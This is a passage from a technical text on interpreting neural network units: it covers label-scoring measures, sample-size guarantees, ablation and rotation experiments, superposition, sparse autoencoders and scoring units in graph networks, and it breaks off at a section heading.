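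*CoSy* then compared labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Average AUC was 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT, a method that picks the concept with the highest AUC on labelled images, had 0.73 to 0.96, but it has an advantage in a test that uses AUC. MILAN scored lower than both, although its phrases had come closest to people's descriptions of the same kind of units. Those people had described top images, so agreement with them is weak evidence about the rest of a unit's behaviour. MILAN's scores may also be low because it often produces labels such as "white areas", which an image generator may not be able to draw properly. Every method scored lower in early layers, and it is hard to know how much of this comes from bad labels and how much from patterns that are difficult to put into words or pictures.

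Testing with generated images favours labels that are too narrow. The images generated for "dog" all activate the pet unit. The unit responds just as strongly to cats in the control photographs, but if there are only a few, they hardly lower the score. "Dog" therefore scores about as well as "pet". "Animal" scores worse because some of its images show bears and flamingos.

The cause is that only the generated pictures count as containing the concept. A dog in the control set counts as a non-dog, so the concept list has missing labels from the start. A measure that reacted to missing labels would punish correct labels for this, which is why researchers use AUC and mean activation difference here. Both fail the missing-labels test. (Oikarinen and colleagues list this version of AUC as "inverse AUC".)

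Ratings of top images don't catch labels that are too broad, and generated images don't catch labels that are too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining them. Ratings can give recall and generated images precision, from which F1 is calculated as twice their product divided by their sum. For the pet unit, F1 is 1 for "pet", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal", which ranks the labels correctly. However, the images a generator produces for "animal" are not a representative sample of animals. If they are mostly dogs and cats, "animal" will look more precise than it is.

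Even a high score on generated images leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. Bouanani and colleagues tested three existing labelling methods and their own on convolutional units and sparse-autoencoder directions. Average AUC on generated images was between 0.81 and 0.90. They also had a model similar to CLIP rate how well each label fitted real photographs, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.28 with the activations. The ratings therefore explain roughly 5% to 8% of the variation in activation, though some of the shortfall may come from errors in the ratings. The ranking of labelling methods also depends a good deal on the test. Their own method scored highest on how strongly generated images activated the units, while linear explanations, which fit weights to the whole range of activations, scored highest on correlation.

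### What a guarantee covers

All these scores come from a limited set of images, the probe set. Yan and colleagues used machine learning theory to work out how far a score on this set can be from the score on an unlimited supply of similar images. In supervised learning, an algorithm searches for a network that matches fixed labels on the training images, while in unit labelling it searches for a concept that matches a fixed unit on the probe images. The probe set therefore corresponds to the training set, and a label that fits the probe images by chance corresponds to overfitting.

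The theory therefore carries over with little change. Let $\hat{s}(c)$ be the score of concept $c$ on the probe set and $s(c)$ its true score. Let $r(\delta)$ be an error that a single concept's score exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. For a list $C$ of concepts, it is then true with probability at least $1 - \delta$ that

$$|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \le r(\delta/|C|) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

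The division by $|C|$ accounts for the search, since each extra concept is another chance of a lucky match. The chosen concept's true score is therefore at most $2r(\delta/|C|)$ below that of the best concept in the list. One $r$ allows for the chosen concept's measured score being too high, and the other for the best concept's measured score being too low.

With 1,000 images on which the unit fires or the concept is present, the error bound for IoU across all of Broden's concepts is 0.073, so the chosen label's IoU could be about 0.15 below that of the best label. The average IoU in the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied was 0.059, so the guarantee rules nothing out there. Reducing the gap to 0.02 would take about 54,000 such images. Lengthening the list of candidate labels widens the bound slowly, because the list's size enters only through a logarithm. Allowing all 12 billion three-concept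 formulas instead of 1,197 single concepts widens the bound by a factor of about 1.6.

The amount of data needed varies between measures. When a concept appears in one image in 1,000, the bound for AUC is about 32 times as wide as the bound for accuracy. Generated images help because researchers can make as many examples of a rare concept as they like. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy stabilized fastest for both common and rare concepts. But accuracy is among the least useful measures because it fails both tests for measures.

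The guarantee assumes a finite list of concepts and probe images drawn independently from the kind of images that matter. The second assumption often fails, as we saw with the units whose labels changed from "pool table" to "horse" between two image collections. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the fit between unit and label. If every concept on the list fits badly, the method will still reliably find the one that fits best.

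### How often a label changes

A more practical check is to repeat the labelling on resampled probe sets. Yan and colleagues did this 100 times with both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect gave a unit its most frequent label in 67% of runs for ResNet-50, 51% for ViT-B/16 and 54% for ConvNeXt-Base. It was less stable than Network Dissection on the first two networks and much more stable on the third. For ViT-B/16, it took about six CLIP-Dissect labels per unit to cover 90% of the runs. These percentages also count label changes that may be harmless, such as "bus" for "autobus".

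Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one. They start with the most frequent label and add others until the set accounts for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. If the right label were not in the set, it could have come up in at most five runs, which is practically impossible if each run has at least an even chance of finding it.

This chance depends on the right label being in the list and having a clear lead over the others. The IoU bound requires about 6,800 relevant images for an even chance if the right label leads Broden's other concepts by 0.05, and about 170,000 if it leads by 0.01. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. Resampling can show that a label is unreliable, but not that it is right. For example, if every carton in the probe set has a cat in it, a neuron that detects cartons may be labelled "cat" in all 100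 runs.

Resampling is fast enough to do routinely, because the slow step, running the images through the network, has to happen only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

### A checklist for a labelled unit

1. Find out whether the test included images on which the unit does not fire. If it used only top images, try a broader word and see whether it does just as well.
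2. If the test used generated images, try a narrower word.
3. Look for IoU, F1, AUPRC or correlation, and compare the score with that of a random label. For a rare concept, ignore accuracy.
4. Check that the test images are not the ones that the method used to choose the label, and that they resemble what the network normally processes.
5. Ask how often the label survives resampling and which label came second.
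6. Treat the label as a description of when the unit fires. Whether the network needs the unit is a separate question, which requires ablation.

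## Testing whether the single unit matters

A label can pass every test on that checklist even if its unit has no effect on the network's output. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the predictions. For example, a unit would represent addition if it were active whenever the network adds and the network could no longer add without it. Ablation tests the second condition.

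A layer of 256 units has infinitely many directions (weighted combinations of its units). If most of these match concepts as well as the units do, there is little reason to study units in particular, even those that meet both conditions. Researchers have tested this by comparing units with other directions.

### Ablating class-selective units

An early test went against the idea that units with a clear meaning are the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured how much worse each network did on test images without the unit, and compared this with the unit's class selectivity,

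$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted which units mattered. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than others.

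A second set of experiments supported the same conclusion. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as units were removed. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any one unit. Morcos and colleagues warn that methods based on highly selective units, including synthesising images that excite them, may be misleading.

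Two features of the design limit that warning. First, the measure of selectivity concerns the network's output classes. Suppose a network sorts rooms into ten kinds, five of which contain lamps. A perfect lamp detector with an average activation of 2 in those five classes and 0 in the others has a selectivity of only 0.38, because four of the nine remaining classes also activate it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as lamps, though they found similar results when they repeated the experiments with a measure that gives credit for information about several classes. Second, they judged importance by performance on all classes together.

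### Losses on particular classes

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. One unit in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over the classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the layer's units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

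Even an arbitrary change to the network will hurt one of the 365 classes most, so these figures need a baseline. To provide one, Zhou and colleagues deleted random directions from the same layer instead of units. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, the largest class losses were smaller than those from deleting units.

They also confirmed the earlier result. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy, but the more it hurt the worst-hit class. Removing a unit that only one class needs can lower that class's accuracy by 50 points and overall accuracy by just 0.14, while removing a unit that lowers every class's accuracy by half a point lowers the overall figure by 0.5. Overall accuracy therefore gives more weight to units that affect many classes, which makes it the wrong measure for a unit that is supposed to detect one thing.

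For concept detectors, it matters more whether a unit's labels predict which classes suffer when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's IoU scores with all of Network Dissection's concepts, which scene class its removal would harm most. On the units of two other AlexNets, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. The concept scores clearly carry information about what the network uses a unit for, although the classifier was wrong more often than right.

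The amount of damage also depends on training. AlexNet normally uses dropout only in the layers after the convolutional ones. When the researchers also switched off a random half of the last convolutional layer's units at each training step, the network had to spread its information across units. No single unit was very important to any class any more, Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units in that layer, and accuracy fell by about two points.

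### A few units for each class

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scenes. For the class "ski resort", the researchers ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts in the training images. They measured accuracy on new images after removing each group, so a unit that ranked high by luck could not inflate the result. The first column of figures gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else on a balanced set, and the second gives accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes.

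| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Recognizing ski resorts depends almost entirely on 20 units, or 4% of the layer, and the network's other abilities hardly depend on them. Ski resorts are typical in this respect. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

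The researchers chose these units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and only then looked at the labels. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which is about what a person would have guessed. A broader result supports this handpicked example. Units that were among the top four for many classes matched their concepts more closely than units that were important to one class or none. This makes sense if the network recognizes scenes by the objects in them, since trees help to identify dozens of scenes.

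The same units help explain adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to the pixels make a network give a wrong answer. In one example, the network classified an attacked photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. The picture looked the same to a person, but the changes had lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those important to the original class and the false one.

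However, a classifier has no output for "snow", so removing its snow unit can show that it gets worse at recognizing ski resorts, but can't directly show that it has lost the concept of snow. A network that generates images allows a direct check, because we can see whether snow disappears from the images.

### Switching units off and on in image generators

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to turn a random list of numbers into a realistic picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied Network Dissection to GAN generators by comparing each unit's activation map with the objects in the finished picture. They then switched units off and on to see which objects disappeared or appeared. Some units caused visual flaws, and removing them improved the pictures.

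*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tests a generator that produces outdoor scenes with churches. The researchers set to zero the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 pictures, tree area shrank by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. The researchers take this to mean that the generator computes parts of the building that the tree would have hidden, though later layers might instead fill in a wall once nothing stands in front of it.

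They also did the reverse and forced 20 door units to a high value at one place in the picture. On a building, this usually produced a door that fitted the building's style and size, most easily where there was already a window. In a tree or in the sky, it produced almost nothing. So the door units can cause a door to appear, but their effect depends on the rest of the picture.

This is the most direct evidence that units can play the role their labels suggest, because changing the units changes the named object. The evidence is for groups of units, though. Twenty tree units account for about half of the trees, so other units must produce the rest. In a generator for kitchens, the activation of a single window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but many pictures had windows even though the unit was inactive.

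### What ablation cannot show

Redundancy of this kind makes ablation hard to interpret, because a small drop in accuracy after removing one unit is weak evidence that its concept is unimportant. If two units both detect snow and the next layer responds to whichever is stronger, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both could ruin the recognition of ski resorts. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some features in several units at once. It also found that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

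Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add a second problem. Training adjusts all later layers on the assumption that the unit is there. A loss after its removal shows that this finished network relies on the unit, but another network might have learned the task just as well without any such unit. To find out, they trained networks with a modified objective,

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}.$$

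Training makes the loss as small as possible, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages class-selective units and a positive one encourages them.

For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, $\alpha = -1$ lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without intervention. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose about 95% of its selectivity while its accuracy dropped by only around two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity hurt accuracy immediately, and at $\alpha = 5$ the ResNet-18's accuracy was about 25%.

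A network could satisfy the modified objective by moving class information from single units to combinations of units, which the formula does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as they strengthened the penalty, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations.

These experiments show that a network can classify images well with very little class selectivity. They are less informative about concept detectors, because a unit that detects snow or wheels may be useful for many classes and so already have low class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes follow-up work in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the image, while higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks.

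If networks can work without selective units, it is odd that they keep learning them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai et al., 2023) tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first passes through the data, fell over the next three to five, and settled at a lower level. Removing the most selective units harmed performance more during the early peak than later. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the finished network significantly worse, but suppressing it only after the fifth pass made little difference.

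They suggest that the selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from a crude first solution that later layers could use before better features existed. This fits the finding that such units are dispensable in a fully trained network. Even at the peak, however, removing random units from these layers did more damage than removing selective ones. In the last block of layers, removing selective units did more damage throughout training. Most of the concept detectors with clear roles, such as the bed and snow units, also come from the last convolutional layer of their networks, so results from early layers are probably weak evidence against them.

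Freiesleben concludes from the literature that networks do not represent human concepts in individual units, because units often match their concepts only weakly and do not play the concepts' role. This seems right if representing a concept requires a strict one-to-one match, since removing the bed unit lowered recognition of bedrooms by 15 points but left most of it intact. But the ablations do not justify the stronger claim that units play no part in that role, if that is what he means. The network relies heavily on small groups of units to recognise particular classes, and the units' labels give some indication of which classes those are.

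### Units and random directions

Before Network Dissection, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already challenged the idea that single units are special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they reported that several methods of analysis found no difference between single units in high layers and random combinations of those units. They proposed that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. If they were right, finding a unit that seems to detect lamps would not show that the unit is special, because any direction in that space would also seem to match something nameable.

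Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating a layer. For example, a layer might have only two units, one for lamps and one for chairs. A photograph of a lamp produces the activations (4, 0), and a photograph of a chair produces (0, 4). A 45-degree rotation replaces the two units with two new directions. The first new value is the sum of the old ones divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and the second is the chair value minus the lamp value, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The lamp photograph now produces (2.8, −2.8) and the chair photograph (2.8, 2.8). The first direction responds equally to lamps and chairs, so it no longer detects either. The rotation loses no information, because rotating the values back by 45 degrees recovers the originals.

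Bau and colleagues did the same with the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$ and $Q$ is a random rotation, the rotated output is $r = Qf(x)$. The rest of the network, $g$, can undo the rotation before it does anything else:

$$g(Q^{\top} r) = g(Q^{\top} Q f(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

The rotated network therefore gives exactly the same answers as the original, but it has 80% fewer unique detectors. If concepts were equally common in all directions, the number should have stayed about the same. Partial rotations gave intermediate results, with fewer detectors at larger rotations.

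The experiment refutes the idea that any direction is as interpretable as a unit, at least for this layer and this way of counting detectors. It also shows that we can't infer how interpretable a network's units are from its accuracy, because the two networks are equally accurate but have very different numbers of detectors. Zhou and colleagues' ablations of random directions, which use a different measure, also support the view that units are special.

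The 2013 observation may still have been correct. A random direction has its highest values on images where several units with large weights fire together, and these images may well resemble one another. Someone looking at a handful of the top images could then see a theme, even if the direction's overlap with any single concept is low over 63,000 images.

The rotation compares the units only with random directions, which are weak competitors, so it leaves open whether some other set of directions would match concepts better. Suppose each of the 256 units responded to two unrelated things. A random direction would then blend hundreds of things, so the units would match concepts much better than it does, but a direction for each separate thing would be better still. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of units with the highest class selectivity, and these were always more selective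 than the single units. Any search for a maximum would produce some of that gain, but the result does mean that the units are not the best directions by that measure.

### Why ReLU can favour single units

The training objective does not require each unit to represent one concept. Some concepts probably align with individual units because ReLU sets negative values to zero in each unit separately.

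Without ReLU, one could rotate any layer, build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights, and get an equally good network, so training would not favor one rotation over another. Bau and colleagues could rotate their layer harmlessly because they did it after ReLU and undid it before the next layer. Rotating before ReLU changes which values ReLU sets to zero. Suppose a lamp gives two units the values (2.8, 2.8), and a chair, stored at a right angle to it, gives (2.8, −2.8). ReLU leaves the lamp unchanged but turns the chair into (2.8, 0). This point is halfway between the two directions, so projecting it onto each gives about 2 for both "lamp" and "chair". If each concept had its own unit, both would have passed through ReLU unchanged.

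When a concept has its own unit, ReLU can also remove small fluctuations that occur when the concept is absent. For example, if a lamp unit has a value of 4 when a lamp is present and varies between −0.5 and 0.5 otherwise, subtracting 1 before ReLU gives 3 for lamps and 0 for everything else.

This explains a tendency that networks can avoid, for example by adding a constant that keeps both values positive and subtracting it in the next layer. The tendency should also be weaker where information passes between layers without a step that acts on each unit separately, as in much of a transformer.

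### Three features in two units

The most common objection to single units is that many respond to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes such polysemantic units in the fully connected layers of an image classifier. For one unit, the synthetic image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the search started. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), polysemanticity is one of the main reasons researchers prefer directions to units.

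Superposition offers an explanation. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. It can still hold three features if it is willing to let them overlap a little. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use three directions at 120 degrees to one another, which can stand for lamps, dogs and wheels here:

$$\text{lamp} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{dog} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \quad \text{wheel} = (-1,\ 0).$$

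When a picture contains several of these things, their values add up. To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two values by the feature's matching coordinate, adds the products and applies ReLU.

| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lamp, dog and wheel before ReLU | Lamp, dog and wheel after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
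| wheel | −1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| lamp and dog | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one thing in the picture, the readings of −0.5 are interference from the overlap, and ReLU removes them. Two things at once weaken each other's readings, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works best when the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about one in a hundred pictures with any of them has more than one. At 50%, that share rises to 57%, and the network would do better to drop one feature and give the others a unit each.

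Ivanov and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on superposition to express how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. For a feature with coordinates $W_i$, it is

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Here each feature has length 1, and its dot product with each of the other two is −0.5, so $D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. Each of the three features gets two thirds of a dimension, which adds up to the two dimensions available. A feature at right angles to all the others would have $D = 1$.

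Unit 1 shows what this does to labels and to ablation. It has positive values for lamps and dogs, so a search over its top images would label it "lamp or dog". Setting it to zero hardly affects either of them: a lamp still gives a reading of 0.75 for "lamp", and a dog gives 0.75 for "dog". But wheels vanish altogether, because the network stored them as a negative value of unit 1. Both the label and the ablation are accurate, and together they are baffling until one knows the three directions. (A unit that comes after ReLU has no negative values, so this exact case can only arise elsewhere, but ablation can affect features that a unit's top images do not show in any layer with superposition.)

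A unit can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. The network may spread each feature over several units even if it has no more features than units. Ivanov and colleagues also point out that some features overlap because they are related, as the days of the week are, and that removing this overlap would lose information.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores its features in overlapping directions, the obvious next step is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It rewrites the layer's activations $h$ as a sum of directions $d_i$, each with a strength $f_i$ of zero or more:

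$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Training adjusts the directions, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b_i$ to make the following as small as possible:

$$\Big\| h - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every direction in use, so each activation should be the sum of only a few directions. There are usually many more directions than units.

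The two-unit example shows why this can work. Describing a lamp, (0.5, 0.87), with the two units takes strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, while describing it with the lamp direction takes only 1. If most pictures contain at most one thing, the three directions that describe them with the least total strength are those for lamps, dogs and wheels. This is no longer true when things often occur together. In the simple version where $w_i = d_i$ and $b_i = 0$, a picture with a lamp and a dog has the activations (1, 0), but the reconstruction is only (0.5, 0).

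Oikarinen and colleagues define a unit broadly enough to include such directions, since each direction, like a neuron, has one value per input. All the measures for testing labels therefore apply to directions too, with the same faults.

For image networks, the blind ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) are good evidence that people find these directions more coherent than single units. But a sparse autoencoder does not make every network equally easy to interpret, since people in the 2026 clicking test by Colin and colleagues did much better on some networks than on others. Neither result shows how much the network uses the directions.

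In their survey, Barez and colleagues list several known failures of sparse autoencoders, including directions that never activate, near-copies of the same direction, and directions that change when training starts from different random values. The last failure weakens the claim that the directions were already in the network, because a feature that belongs to the network should turn up in every run. The survey also lists feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one direction into several narrower ones. A dog direction might become one direction for each of several breeds, and nothing in the network determines which level of detail is right. Researchers choose the number of directions, much as they choose the threshold in Network Dissection, and a larger set is more likely to contain one that matches a concept.

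A direction, like a single unit, may also do one thing when it is weakly active and something else when it is strongly active. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that in a network with ReLU, scaling up an activation can switch later units on or off, whereas without ReLU, doubling the activation would only double its effects in later layers. A name based on a direction's strongest examples may therefore again fail to cover the rest.

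Ivanov and colleagues object that a list of directions leaves out how the directions relate. They imagine a network with three dimensions that stores rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane and heads and tails as opposite ends of the remaining axis. A sparse autoencoder would return five directions but would not show that they form two groups or that the first three form a cycle.

They also cite an ablation result from a language model, Gemma 2 2B, in which researchers had to ablate 2,538 directions from sparse autoencoders to control whether the model refused a request. Some "backup" directions became active only when others were suppressed. Redundancy therefore seems to complicate the ablation of directions as well as units.

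## Scoring units in a graph network

Xuanyuan and colleagues labelled the units of graph networks by adapting the formula search that Mu and Andreas developed for image and language networks. They still apply a threshold to a unit's activations, compare the result with concept masks, and build formulas by beam search. But they changed the source of the masks, the choice of threshold and the score, and each change affects what a high score means.

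### Base concepts on nodes

To score a vision unit on "lamp", people must first outline the lamps in a set of photographs. For a graph, a short program can compute the concept masks exactly, because each base concept is a property of a node and its surroundings.

| Base concept | Marks a node if | Steps the concept reaches |
|---|---|---|
| is(X) | it has type X | 0 |
| next-to(X, Y, ...) | its neighbours include all the listed types | 1 |
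| degree-is(n) | it has exactly n neighbours | 1 |
| degree-greater(n) | it has more than n neighbours | 1 |
| nb-next-to(X, Y, ...) | it has a neighbour that is next to all the listed types | 2 |
| nb-degree-is(n) | it has a neighbour with exactly n neighbours | 2 |
| nb-degree-greater(m, n) | at least m of its neighbours have more than n neighbours each | 2 |

A unit has one activation per node and a mask has one yes-or-no value per node, so the two can be compared node by node, without enlarging the activation map first as Network Dissection does.

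Xuanyuan and colleagues chose base concepts to suit the task for each data set, and kept them simple enough for non-experts to understand. MUTAG, a collection of molecules sorted by whether they cause mutations, has fewer than 30 base concepts, which cover seven atom types and small numbers of neighbours. The concepts for the film-industry graphs all concern numbers of neighbours, with cut-offs from 1 to 99.

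As in vision, the search keeps the ten best formulas at each step. It extends each of them with a base concept or its negation, joined by AND or OR. With 28 base concepts, this produces about 1,100 new formulas per step, compared with 33,000 in the image search. There are only about 700,000 formulas of three concepts, so a computer could probably score them all, which La Rosa and Gilpin call infeasible in most settings in vision. (The pseudocode in the graph paper differs from its text here, and combines the formulas in the beam only with one another.)

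### The score

Let $C_G$ be the nodes of graph $G$ that a concept marks, $F_G$ the nodes where the unit's activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and $h_v$ the activation at node $v$. For a data set $D$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{G \in D} \frac{|C_G \cap F_G|}{|C_G \cup F_G|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{v \in C_G} h_v}{\sum_{v \in G} h_v}.$$

The first fraction is the IoU, and the second is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on the marked nodes. Both lie between 0 and 1. The score uses the threshold that gives the highest average over the graphs.

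This is evidently the paper's intent, but its printed equations contradict one another. The product has a minus sign in front of it, so a perfect match gets −1, yet a unit counts as a concept detector if the average is close to 0, which is the value for no match. The next equation takes the minimum over thresholds and then the maximum over concepts, which, with the minus sign, picks the best threshold for each concept and then the worst concept. The pseudocode takes the maximum over thresholds, which would pick the worst threshold. The version that Xuanyuan and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2023 has the same equations. They also report units with "a perfect score of 1", so the score must rise with match quality. Anyone who wants to reproduce their exact numbers can check the public code.

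The second fraction makes the score penalize labels that are too narrow more than labels that are too broad. Take a unit with equal activations at four nodes and zero elsewhere. A label that covers two of the four has an IoU of 0.5 and covers half of the activation, so it scores 0.25. A label that covers all four plus four other nodes also has an IoU of 0.5, but it covers all of the activation, so it scores 0.5.

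### Nitrobenzene

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbons with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached to one of them. MUTAG has no node type for hydrogen, so the molecule's graph has nine nodes. Suppose a unit's activation is 2.0 at the nitrogen, 1.5 at each oxygen, 0.5 at the carbon attached to the nitro group, and 0 at the other five carbons. The unit's total activation over the graph is then 5.5.

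At a threshold of 1.0, the unit fires at the nitrogen and both oxygens. The label "nitrogen or oxygen" marks the same three atoms, so the IoU is 1. These atoms account for 5.0 of the unit's total activation of 5.5, so the score is 1 × 5.0/5.5 = 0.91.

The label "next to an oxygen" marks only the nitrogen. At the same threshold, its IoU is 1/3 and its score is 0.12. If the threshold is raised to 1.5, the unit fires only at the nitrogen and the IoU rises to 1. But the nitrogen has only 2.0 of the 5.5, so the score cannot exceed 0.36. The two labels would have tied on IoU alone. Without the second fraction, a search that can choose its own threshold could raise it until the unit fires at a single node, then give a perfect score to any label that marks only that node.

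| Label | Atoms it marks | Best threshold | IoU | Share of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| next to an oxygen | nitrogen | 1.5 | 1 | 2.0/5.5 | 0.36 |
| has a neighbour with exactly three neighbours | nitrogen, both oxygens, three carbons | 0 | 4/6 | 5.5/5.5 | 0.67 |
| nitrogen or oxygen | nitrogen, both oxygens | 1.0 | 1 | 5.0/5.5 | 0.91 |
| nitrogen or next to a nitrogen | nitrogen, both oxygens, one carbon | 0 | 1 | 5.5/5.5 | 1.00 |
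| does not have exactly two neighbours | nitrogen, both oxygens, one carbon | 0 | 1 | 5.5/5.5 | 1.00 |

"Nitrogen or oxygen" is a good label but not the best one. Two labels score a perfect 1 because they also include the carbon with the weak activation. One mentions nitrogen, while the other is a single negated base concept that doesn't refer to any kind of atom. The negated concept works because the five carbons with no activation happen to be the only atoms here with exactly two neighbours.

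### Graphs without the concept

Another molecule can distinguish the two perfect labels. Chlorobenzene is the same ring with a chlorine in place of the nitro group, so a nitro detector shouldn't fire on any of its atoms. If the unit doesn't, "does not have exactly two neighbours" has an IoU of 0, because it marks the chlorine and the carbon bonded to it. "Nitrogen or next to a nitrogen" correctly marks nothing, but its union with the unit's firing is then empty, so its IoU is 0/0. The paper doesn't state how it scores such graphs. These are the averages over the two molecules under three possible rules.

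| Rule for an empty union | Nitrogen or next to a nitrogen | Does not have exactly two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| counts as 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left out of the average | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| counts as 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Under the first rule, the unit gets no credit for correctly staying inactive, and the labels remain tied. No label can score higher under this rule than the share of graphs that contain its concept. If 60 of 100 molecules have a nitro group, and the label "nitrogen or oxygen" scores 0.91 on each of these and has an empty union on the rest, its average is 0.55, 0.91 or 0.95, depending on the rule. Scores for rare concepts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

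Network Dissection avoids this problem by adding up the intersections and unions over all images before dividing, so an image with neither the concept nor any firing adds zero to both sums. Averaging over graphs also gives small graphs as much weight as large ones. If unit and label agree on the only relevant node of a small graph, but in a large graph share 10 of the 40 nodes that either one marks, the average IoU is 0.63, while the IoU of the summed counts is 11/41 = 0.27. Both scores are valid, but they measure different things, and the choice matters for discussion threads because they can vary a great deal in size.

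### Formulas that a unit can compute

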